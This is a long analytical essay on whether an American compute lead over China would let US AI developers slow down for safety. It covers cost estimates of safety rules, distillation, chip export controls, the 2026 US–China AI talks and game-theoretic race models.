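Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the rhetoric of the AI race, thinks the idea of a contest for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he says that almost all its promoters are in the West, that many of them stand to profit from it, and that the real race to AGI is mainly among American companies. As evidence, Transformer's article, which draws on research its author did with him, reports that the Chinese government's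 main plan for AI does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute for one large project. But the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they want to build AGI.

Even if there is no race, talk of one could start it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Cave warned in 2018 that race rhetoric carries risks of its own, according to *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019). Arbel and Tokson explain that this could happen if each country sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more in response, which would make both countries' fears seem justified.

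The lobbying record is strong evidence that companies use the China argument against rules, but much weaker evidence that export controls led them to do so, because Zuckerberg was making the argument four years before the controls began. The argument also doesn't always succeed. The House of Representatives passed the moratorium on state laws in May 2025, but, as Abiri notes, it never became law.

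It also matters whether companies believe what they say about China. Arbel and Tokson write that a race may put real pressure on developers or give those that neglect safety "a convenient alibi." If the pressure is real, a wide lead over China should relieve it, and Amodei is right that safety laws would then be easier to pass. If the race is only an alibi, a wider lead will not make companies more careful, and they will find another reason to oppose the laws. Companies' lobbying after tighter controls have put China further behind could help show which is true, because those that feel real pressure should then drop the China argument or accept binding rules.

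### Whether level rivals would race harder still

Supporters of a safety margin have a good reply, which is that evenly matched rivals also want the prize and hear warnings about China, and have the added fear of losing. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind. The invented payoffs in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table also fit the reply. A country gains 2 points by racing if its rival is racing, but only 1 if its rival holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution that only the order of the numbers matters, so the table illustrates the reply without proving it.

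Critics of the safety margin therefore have to show that a leader moves at least as fast as it would if a rival were level with it, not just that it moves fast. If no lead ever seems large enough, the leader will go at the same speed whatever its margin, and the lead will do little for safety but no great harm. A prize that grows with the lead is more worrying, because it could make the leader speed up. The China argument does harm if the campaign for controls makes politicians less willing to pass safety rules.

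Many critics reject the comparison with a close race because they think America and China could avoid racing. Katzke and Futerman reach much the same conclusion as Carlsmith, and think that ways of checking compliance could provide the necessary trust. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may make sense against an opponent that is certain to race. But they don't think China is certain to race, and they argue that America's behavior affects China's. On this view, the campaign for a lead could do more harm than the lead does good, by turning a rival that might have cooperated into one that races.

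How much harm the chip controls do depends on how likely an international safety agreement was without them. Triolo, in The Cairo Review, blames American policy for blocking progress on an international safety regime. But Aschenbrenner would say that no such agreement could have held, and the controls have not ended all contact. In 2026, more than three years after the first controls, Transformer noted a report that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI.

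## The case that caution does not depend on a lead

Amodei and his critics disagree about what a country would do with a lead, but both sides treat caution as a large sacrifice that the leading country makes alone. Some writers think ordinary safety work takes so few resources that a country can do it with or without a lead. Others think a slowdown will work only if China slows down too, in which case the size of the American lead matters much less than the prospects for an agreement.

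### The price of testing and reporting

In a 2025 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander quantifies the first argument. He starts from an American advantage of about ten to one in total compute, which he thinks amounts to a lead of one to two years. He estimates the cost of three safety bills: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and a federal proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball. By his account, the bills mainly require the largest developers to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report any that could to the government.

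Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests on published models, which Alexander estimates costs them $5 million and $15 million a year respectively. He allows $25 million for a large company to run its own. He expected training GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add at most 0.1 percent. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would raise the cost about tenfold, to 1 percent. He adds another 1 percent for outside audits and a way of verifying where chips are, which he expects to be demanded next. With this 2 percent added, the United States could train a model about 9.8 times as big as China's best one, instead of 10 times.

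In the toy formula, with compute growing fourfold a year, a 2 percent rise in costs sets the leader back about five days. Alexander thinks the rules might even lengthen the lead, because SB 53 makes companies disclose how they protect their model weights from theft, and tracking chips would make them harder to smuggle.

Alexander thinks chip sales matter far more. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress in which the United States adds 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggles chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continues. Selling China a more advanced Nvidia chip, as the Trump administration was then considering, would cut the advantage to about two to one. He therefore finds it odd that some people oppose safety rules for fear of China and also want to sell it chips. He supports export controls as a way to win the race, but he thinks companies can do today's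 safety work without them.

Rohit Krishnan agrees with most of these points but not with the conclusion. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argues that a company cannot keep compliance separate from the rest of its work, because the extra coordination slows everyone down. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, work in its legal department, and he thinks the department slows the business by much more than that. He also expects rules to accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008, and to put off some of the young researchers the companies want to hire.

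Krishnan gives no figure for the slowdown at Facebook, and he accepts that the lawyers may prevent enough harm to justify it. But he has found a weakness in Alexander's arithmetic. Alexander treats safety as a cost added to each training run, which sets the leader back once, whereas friction slows progress, so the loss grows every year. If rules made American developers 10 percent slower and nothing slowed their rivals, the Americans would lose more than a month each year, and a six-month lead would be gone in about five years.

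The two also disagree about China. Alexander thinks its leaders don't really believe in superintelligence and hope to win by using slightly weaker models in factories, drones and schools. So he worries less about rules for a few companies that train models than about laws like Colorado's, which burdens every school or business that uses AI to make decisions. Krishnan replies that the head of DeepSeek does believe in superintelligence, and that Beijing has often redirected enormous amounts of money once it saw a strategic opportunity.

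In Krishnan's decision tree, whether safety rules would make the United States lose the race depends on how fast AI improves and how long the American advantage lasts. If AI improves itself and China is close behind, rules that slow American developers are a disaster. If the tenfold American advantage in compute lasts, being six months slower might be fine. Krishnan also regards much safety work as ordinary engineering that companies would do anyway.

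### When a test finds something

If a model passes a safety test, the developer has only paid for the test, which might cost $25 million. But suppose the test finds that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, and the developer trains nothing stronger for six months while it works out how to prevent this. The developer has then also lost six months of progress.

The toy formula puts both kinds of cost on the same scale. The table assumes that the leader begins with ten times its rival's compute and that compute grows fourfold a year.

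| What the leader does | Effective compute lead afterwards | Time given up |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 2 percent more for training | 9.8 to 1 | 5 days |
| Pays 10 percent more for training | 9.1 to 1 | 25 days |
| Stops for three months | 7.1 to 1 | 3 months |
| Stops for six months | 5 to 1 | 6 months |

A six-month stop sets the leader back about 35 times as much as the rules Alexander has in mind. He acknowledges that safety rules may one day be strong enough to slow American AI substantially. He thinks this could happen around the time China solves its chip shortage, probably in the 2030s, when the United States could no longer rely on its compute advantage for "breathing room." So he and Amodei agree that a lead makes a long slowdown easier to sustain.

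Alexander's arithmetic shows that a narrow lead is a poor excuse for skipping tests. A company that is six months ahead and won't give up five days for testing probably wouldn't give up three months if it were two years ahead.

### Slowing down together

A country that slows down alone can do so only until its lead runs out. If both countries agree to stop, the one behind stays behind, and the pause can last as long as the agreement holds. A two-month lead would then allow as long a pause as a two-year lead.

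PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, takes this view. In a passage Alexander quotes, it says it is mainly asking for an international pause under a treaty that China would also have to sign. It argues that China should want such a treaty if enforcement is good enough to guarantee that other countries will stop. Some American politicians have called for a pause without making it conditional on a treaty. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in November 2026 Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, urged Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said this couldn't wait until 2027.

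Someone who thinks a lead is not enough on its own can still support export controls while working for a treaty. Sebastian Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the controls get in the way of a treaty. He supported them in 2022 but had come to doubt them by 2026, when he debated them with his colleague Chris McGuire in the council's podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*.

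Mallaby argues that the Biden administration faced danger both from a China with powerful AI and from the spread of the technology to terrorists and rogue states. He thinks that by treating China as the enemy, the administration lost the partner it needed against that spread, because a country that cannot buy American chips has little reason to help America police AI. On a trip to China, he heard academics and company heads debate how to align models with human intentions. He came home thinking that Washington was wrong to assume nobody there would talk about safety.

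He has in mind a bargain like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let countries have civilian nuclear power if they did not build weapons. The United States and China would both stop the release of powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. They would then help supply AI to other countries that accepted the same limit. The deal might make terrorism less likely, but it would not limit how fast either country trained new models, so China might well accept it and still refuse to slow down.

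### Whether a lead helps in bargaining

McGuire, who worked on the chip controls at the White House under Biden, told Mallaby that officials had considered managing AI jointly with China but thought it much riskier than a large American advantage. They also doubted that China would negotiate in good faith because, in McGuire's view, China sees arms control as something the United States used to make the Soviet Union lose the Cold War.

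McGuire is open to talks. He points out that Washington and Moscow, while enemies, quietly cooperated on locks that kept thieves and rogue insiders from using nuclear weapons. No government wants a model in circulation that makes biological weapons easy to build, so he thinks China would have reason to cooperate on preventing that whether or not it could buy American chips. He would still secure the lead first, because if the United States gave up its advantage to get a deal and then fell behind, it would have to trust China to keep its side.

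A lead could also give a country bargaining power, and Anthropic's 2028 paper predicts more leverage over Beijing. A country two years ahead could offer to sell chips if China allowed inspectors into its largest data centers and both countries limited their training runs. It would also have less to fear from cheating, because a rival would need a long time to catch up. But China might reject any agreement that kept it in second place, and the United States might see little reason to offer one if it expected to win anyway.

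The United States can bargain with its lead only if it is willing to give up some of that lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent showed no such willingness in November 2026, when he said that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. He also said that chip restrictions would be in place and that competition would not affect what the two countries had agreed about military AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If safety and chips stay separate, negotiators cannot offer looser chip restrictions in return for safety commitments.

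Amodei wants the United States to keep the controls while seeking coordination with China. If the talks succeed, both countries can slow down for longer than the American lead alone would allow. If they fail, the United States can still slow down for as long as its lead allows. This plan is sensible unless Mallaby is right that the controls make the talks more likely to fail.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

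Amodei published his call for slower development in the same month that the US and Chinese governments began a formal dialogue on AI. China's commerce ministry announced on September 24 that the first session had taken place during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led it. Two days later, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the countries would hold another round in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue only because Trump prefers to call any kind of AI "super intelligence."

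In these reports, Chinese officials and state media were positive about cooperation but did not take up Amodei's call. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, gave more detail in a commentary republished as Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The commentary said the prospects for cooperation were better than a few months earlier. The account wanted the November round to define what counts as a major risk and decide which incidents each country must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. It also wanted China and other countries to have a fuller role in discussions of AI. None of this would require either country to train models more slowly.

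China's silence about a slowdown may mean that it isn't interested, or only that the US government hasn't proposed one. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. At the same summit, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In public, then, the leading country was less willing to accept limits than the one behind it. Xi's position is also easier to take, because limits on the most advanced models would affect American companies first.

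The dialogue had produced little by the beginning of December. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement included this. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that who would staff the incident channel and how alerts would be handled had not been made public. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release. They set the next round for November 27, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but if it took place, it received little coverage.

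Abiri, who coined the term "Regulation Sacrifice," suggested a more demanding agenda in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). He thinks the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. If the governments agreed on the same tests and waiting period, developers in both countries would face the same delay, and an American company could no longer object that a Chinese one was free to skip them.

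Events in November also bear on Mallaby's claim that controls prevent cooperation. The United States issued its rule on rented computing power only three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and by Bessent's account they still reached their understanding on military AI. On December 1, China's commerce ministry called the rule an attempt to suppress Chinese AI, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. So the controls have caused resentment without ending the talks. But neither government has yet had to give up anything it values, and China could willingly exchange warnings about accidents and still refuse to stop training while it is short of chips. Disputes over other issues could also disrupt the talks, because they take place within the trade negotiations, and the trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump,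 Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

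## How many months the United States could give up and stay ahead

How long the United States could slow down alone depends on how soon Chinese developers would catch up. A December 2026 ChinaTalk analysis compiled the main estimates and concluded that the United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down than many people think, because much of China's progress depends on American progress.

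### How far behind Chinese models are

The research organization Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. American models have held the top score since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

In a typical case from Epoch's data, DeepSeek-V3.2, released on December 1, 2025, scored 144.6, while OpenAI's o3, released seven and a half months earlier, scored 146.8. But both scores have margins of error of two to four points, and American scores took three or four months to rise three points during the rest of 2025, so the average gap over many models is more reliable than the gap for any one of them.

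The Substack writer scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the gap also changes abruptly because developers release models only every few weeks or months. Scaling01 adds that these measurements usually show how long ago the leader had the follower's present abilities. But a government deciding whether to slow down needs a forecast of how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present abilities, which depends on future chips, talent and access to American models.

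Other estimates are close to Epoch's. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, and that this gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. Researchers cited in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* put the gap at three to six months.

All of these estimates may understate the lead. Epoch dates models by public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. Chinese developers seem to release theirs sooner. ChinaTalk's analysis therefore adds about two months, which would make the lead nine months. This is the analyst's personal estimate, and outsiders have little way of checking it.

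### How large the compute lead is

The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese developers rent abroad. The ratio between the two countries as a whole is closer to five. According to a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited by Just Security, the United States had about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI compute and China had 14 percent. The AI Futures Project also estimated a fivefold advantage, but expected it to produce a lead of only three to six months because both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses.

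The ratio is much larger for production. According to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. China narrows the difference by buying, renting and smuggling American chips. The ratio between leading developers is probably the most useful for judging the model lead, because chips that run a bank's software don't improve the best model.

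Nobody has an exact count of China's chips. The Institute for Progress puts China's compute at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site relaying the South China Morning Post. A separate count in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* came to about 2.8 million. Smuggling is especially hard to measure, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025.

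Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, the Institute for Progress estimated that a 16-fold compute advantage should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so each doubling adds about 3.25 months.

Under the earlier toy formula, these figures imply that compute grows almost thirteenfold a year, not fourfold. Both rates can be right if, each year, the number of chips grows fourfold and better methods roughly triple each chip's productivity. If total growth were only fourfold, the same 16-fold advantage would be worth 24 months. Converting a compute advantage into months is therefore at least as uncertain as the number of chips.

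### How much Chinese developers recover by copying

Going by compute alone, China should be 13 months behind, but it is only about seven months behind. The Institute for Progress thinks distillation recovers about 6.5 months, or half the expected lead. In the arithmetic above, 6.5 months is two doublings, so copying American models helps Chinese developers about as much as having four times as many chips. 80,000 Hours makes the same comparison.

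Distillation saves so much because a Chinese developer can collect solutions that American models have already found and train on those. American companies now improve their models through reinforcement learning, in which they give a model a goal, such as solving a hard math problem, and let it experiment until it finds a solution. This uses more than half of their compute, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. In one experiment, training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model raised a small model's score on a math test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

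The Institute for Progress based its estimate partly on experiments in which DeepSeek used its R1 model to train smaller ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a math competition, and the largest of the models trained this way scored 72.6 percent. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, they scored 71.5 and 62.1 percent. The smallest model scored only 28.9 percent on AIME and 33.8 percent on GPQA.

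Epoch calls the evidence patchy. The savings in compute varied enormously between tests, and developers may tune distilled models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes compute several times more productive, but not ten times. It also doubts that Chinese developers make up the rest through cleverer methods. Companies with more chips can run more experiments, hire the best-paid researchers, and copy good ideas from Chinese papers as easily as Chinese companies can copy theirs.

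American politicians tend to make a stronger claim. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that "much" of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits as "very jagged", with large gains for skills that a developer has no good way to train on its own and smaller gains elsewhere. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread into mainstream industry but cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do (The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*).

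ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that fast-following has narrowed the gap by somewhat more than 6.5 months in total. For example, Chinese developers can also wait for the prices of training data and practice environments to fall and spend the savings on something else. The analysis concludes that they would be 13 or 14 months behind without fast-following, but this leaves out the two months hidden by unreleased models. If the true gap is nine months and fast-following has narrowed it by 6.5, China would be more than 15 months behind without it, which is more than we would expect from the compute advantage. American talent might account for the difference, or one of the estimates might be too high.

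American companies have started to restrict distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who are collecting it. Anthropic says this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, and OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning has fallen from 54 percent to under 1 percent.

Chinese developers wouldn't necessarily benefit much less if they collected less data from American models. Epoch estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens, or fragments of text, and that the Chinese developer MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's model Claude. A 90 percent cut would still have left MiniMax with 10 billion, though a 99 percent cut would have left it with one billion. Chinese developers can also buy access through resellers, and even if a model's reasoning is hidden, they can still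 see the actions it takes when it writes software. According to ChinaTalk's analysis, coding is where China has copied most and come closest to American models.

### What moving compute to safety would cost

The estimates above allow a simple calculation of what safety work would cost in months. This is arithmetic, not a forecast. If each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months, a country that moves a share *s* of its compute from capabilities to safety gives up:

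months given up = 3.25 × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))

| Share moved to safety | Compute advantage left for capabilities | Months given up | Months left of a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 12.8 to 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 50 percent | 8 to 1 | 3.25 | 3.75 |
| 75 percent | 4 to 1 | 6.5 | 0.5 |

The top American developers could move half their compute to safety and still be almost four months ahead. They would lose little time because each further month of progress takes a large multiple of the previous compute, and halving their compute sets them back only one doubling. They would still lose far more time than under the testing rules whose cost Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten, which would set them back about three days by the same conversion.

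If the advantage holds, a company can keep half its compute on safety for as long as it likes and lose only the 3.25 months, whereas a pause uses up another month of the lead for every month it lasts.

This result depends on several assumptions:

- All the leading American developers move the same share.
- Each doubling is worth 3.25 months whether a developer has a great deal of compute or a little.
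- American and Chinese compute keep growing at the same rate.
- Chinese developers get the same benefit from fast-following as before.
- Safety work does nothing to improve capabilities.
- Moving compute to safety sets progress back once and doesn't slow its later growth.

The last assumption may well be wrong. Epoch says AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, which is how they find better methods. With half as many experiments, they would probably find fewer improvements each year, so the lead would keep shrinking after the initial loss. The calculation is therefore most useful for a temporary shift, such as moving half of all compute to safety for six months.

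The assumption about fast-following probably overstates how many months the leader would give up. Greenblatt proposes that the leader match its rival's compute on capabilities and use the rest for safety. This would move fifteen sixteenths of the leader's compute to safety and give up 13 months. The formula then puts China six months ahead, because it still treats copying as equivalent to having four times as many chips. But Chinese developers cannot overtake American ones by copying models that are no better than their own.

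ByteDance seems to have reached the same conclusion. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese news report described in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he said copying Claude would at best keep narrowing the gap and would make it hard to get ahead.

### A quarter of the lead

In his 2025 interview, Amodei imagined spending six months of a two-year lead on safety, or a quarter of it. The table applies the same ratio to the measured lead, to the lead including the two hidden months, and to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks the United States could secure by 2028. The last column uses the arithmetic above to show what share of its compute the United States would have to give up to shorten its lead by the same number of months.

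| Lead | A quarter of it | Compute the country could move instead |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.75 months | 31 percent |
| 9 months | 2.25 months | 38 percent |
| 12 months | 3 months | 47 percent |
| 24 months | 6 months | 72 percent |

A quarter of a seven-month lead is seven or eight weeks, which is enough for a thorough round of testing but probably not enough to solve a problem that nobody understands yet. Moving almost a third of all compute to safety might achieve more than a pause of that length, if the companies had enough good research to use it on.

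A much longer lead would be hard to get. On these figures, leaving out the hidden months, a 12-month lead would require either ending almost all copying or having about 52 times as much compute as China. A 24-month lead would take about 170 times as much, even with no copying. Reaching Anthropic's upper figure would therefore take something besides more chips and less distillation, such as AI systems that speed up American research.

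In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes talking to people in Washington who wanted a larger lead. When Qian asked how far ahead would be enough, none of them had a clear answer.

### Training more slowly or releasing later

ChinaTalk's analysis describes two ways to slow down. The government could limit the compute American companies use, or their use of AI to automate research. Alternatively, companies could continue building new models but test them for longer before releasing them to the public.

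Limits on training use up part of the American lead, but Chinese developers would also slow down if they had fewer new American advances to copy. *America First*, by mtslive, similarly argues that if Chinese developers depend on American models for progress, they won't necessarily take the lead when those models stop improving.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the United States is seven months ahead and stops improving its models altogether. If Chinese developers continue at their old speed, they will catch up in seven months. If they suddenly have to rely on their own chips, they will need about 13 months. The figure is probably nearer seven, because they could continue to copy the models American developers had already released. After catching up, they would have to make further progress on their own.

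Delaying a model's release can use up much less of the lead. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January. If it releases the model immediately, Chinese developers match it in August, seven months later. If it makes its customers wait until July, and Chinese developers can learn nothing from the model before then, they may not match it until the following February, 13 months after the company finished it.

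This example shows the most a delay could achieve. A real six-month delay would gain less than six months, because Chinese developers also learn from published papers, older models and researchers who change jobs. A longer delay would gain little more, because Chinese developers would reach the same point with their own chips after about 13 months anyway. According to ChinaTalk's analysis, delays should preserve the true lead and might widen it.

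Measurements based on release dates would not show the larger lead. In the example, the American release in July would still come seven months before the Chinese one in February. If the company waited until October, the measured gap would shrink to four months while the true gap remained 13. Politicians who followed the public scores might then conclude that China was catching up and demand an end to the delays.

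Companies would also lose revenue, although probably not all of it would go to Chinese competitors, according to ChinaTalk's analysis. The more serious drawback for safety is that companies can keep building stronger models during the delay. Testers get time to find out whether a model could help criminals, but alignment researchers get no extra time. The analysis suggests combining delays with limits on training, so that some of the lead gained by releasing later could be used to slow development.

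### What could make the lead shorter than it looks

The United States might discover too late that its lead was smaller than it thought. According to Qian, many people are still shaken by DeepSeek's success and worry that China has a secret advantage that tests don't show. Chinese developers tend to release models quickly, which makes a secret advantage less likely, but that could change if Beijing began to treat its best models as military secrets.

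Theft is a greater danger, because a stolen model would erase the lead at once. Delaying a model's release could increase the risk of theft, because the company would have to protect its most valuable model for longer. Better security is therefore worth more to a country that plans to hold models back.

Chinese chipmaking is a slower threat. If China's compute grew fast enough to cut the American advantage from 16-fold to eightfold, the United States would lose 3.25 months of its lead, the same as if it moved half its compute to safety. The Institute for Progress expected China's compute to rise from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027. That would halve the advantage only if American compute stopped growing.

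China would struggle to grow that fast with its own chips. The Institute for Progress expected Huawei to make only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026, according to Feith at the Hudson Institute. Memory is a particular bottleneck. Hindustan Times reports that the Chinese manufacturer CXMT has begun making a type of memory that South Korean companies were shipping in 2022, but that only a fifth of its output is usable. But the bank UBS thinks Chinese companies could supply almost 90 percent of the country's AI processors by 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025. That would make China much less vulnerable to export controls, but it would not close the gap with the United States while China's total supply remains small.

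Self-accelerating AI research would have the largest effect on these calculations. If AI systems made research three times faster in both countries, a seven-month lead would contain as much progress as 21 months do now, and the leader would give up three times as much progress with each month it gave up. A 16-fold compute advantage, which is worth 13 months at today's pace, would be worth little more than four.

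AI may not speed up research equally in both countries. Epoch notes that companies with more compute can run more copies of their best models as researchers, which could widen the gap even if the compute ratio stayed the same. But a Chinese developer that had copied an American model's coding skills through distillation could use them to speed up its own research. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, makes this argument for restricting distillation quickly, and reports MiniMax's claim that one of its models helped with its own training. So slowing down before AI research accelerates would be better for the United States only if the problems that worry alignment researchers are already visible. If they appear only in much more capable systems, the United States may have to slow down when each month of delay would shrink its lead the most.

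### Early effects of the November 2026 rules

The US government's rule on rented computing power, which took effect on November 19, could extend the lead. The Institute for Progress estimated that China rented about 1 million of its 4.6 million H100-equivalents abroad. By a rough calculation, losing all of that would put China a little over one month further behind. The institute had expected China to rent 2.8 million out of 8.8 million by the end of 2027, and losing that much would put it almost two months further behind.

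Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the rule and the new limits on distillation could together have a larger effect, widening the gap from between three and six months to about nine. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model at the time, scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. But Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in ways that lowered Chinese models' relative results, so the difference in scores doesn't show how much the rule has slowed anyone.

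There are some signs of delay in Chinese model releases. *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Lin) describes a Reuters report that Zhipu's next large model, GLM-5.5, had missed its planned November release. A source told Reuters that the US rule on overseas computing could push the release into early 2027 or later. Someone familiar with Moonshot's work said the time between its major models could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all access to computing abroad.

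The rule probably didn't cause all of Zhipu's delay. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5 the month the rule took effect, and some data centers that already serve Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027, to get permission to continue. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the limits on distillation would affect updates to existing models sooner, while the limits on rented compute would have a major effect on large training runs for new models.

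The effect will also vary by company. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centers. Hindustan Times reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and that smaller companies have a much worse outlook because they must keep releasing models to raise money. Middlemen might rent out computing power in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan. The American model lead depends on the best Chinese developer, so it might barely change if Moonshot fell six months behind schedule but ByteDance kept working with its stockpiled chips.

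The shortage may also lead Chinese companies to develop their own chip supply sooner. According to The Straits Times, DeepSeek is reportedly training its next large models on Huawei chips, and Alibaba is training its next Qwen models on its own chips. The venture capitalist Bob Chen told AFP that the new restrictions on chips and distillation amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term, but had also made everyone more determined to switch to domestic chips. If Chinese companies succeed, the controls will have lengthened the United States' lead somewhat for a few years, but left it with less influence over the length of that lead afterwards.

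## What race models and experiments predict for the side that is ahead

Even if the United States can give up a few months and stay ahead, a developer in that position may not want to. Economists and AI researchers have studied this choice with game theory. They write down what each competitor wants and can do, and look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no competitor would want to change on its own. The results are weak evidence of how real companies behave. But anyone who builds such a model has to state exactly which incentives it assumes, which makes it easier to see where supporters and critics of a safety margin disagree.

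### A lead as room for precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a short, often-cited model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so precautions slow a team down. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working as intended and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

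A team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe AI at 1 minus its enmity toward that rival, so a team with enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and it chooses:

safety level = lead ÷ enmity (but never more than 1)

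The lead here is the difference in capability between the top two teams. The formula comes from the second team's choice. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s* × (1 − enmity), where *s* is the leader's safety level. To win, it has to cut its own safety level to just below *s* − lead, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − lead. The two payoffs are equal when *s* is the lead divided by enmity. If the leader's safety level were any higher, the second team would overtake it.

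Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.1, which is a tenth of what a team would gain by dropping all its precautions. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the race ends in disaster 80 percent of the time. If the leader were more careful, the second team would have reason to win by being less careful. Against a safety level of 0.5, for example, the second team could win with a level just under 0.4, and it would prefer that to a rival's victory, which it values at only 0.25. With a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses 0.8 and the risk of disaster falls to 20 percent. With a lead of 0.5 or more, it takes every precaution.

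This is Amodei's argument in mathematical form, but enmity matters as much as the lead. If the lead doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 while enmity doubles from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level stays at 0.4. Export controls could therefore cancel out their own benefit if they made each country dread the other's success.

The effect of a real lead would also depend on how long full precautions take. If they took 28 months, a seven-month lead would count as 0.25 (7/28), and with enmity of 0.5 the leader would choose a safety level of 0.5. If they took only six months, the same lead would let the leader take all of them.

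Armstrong and colleagues also found that more teams usually make the race more dangerous. With maximum enmity and capabilities that vary randomly between 0 and 1, their formulas give an average disaster risk of 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five, because the top two of five teams tend to be closer in capability. The risk for two teams falls to 50 percent if neither knows its own capability or its rival's. Each chooses a moderate safety level because neither can discover that the race is close.

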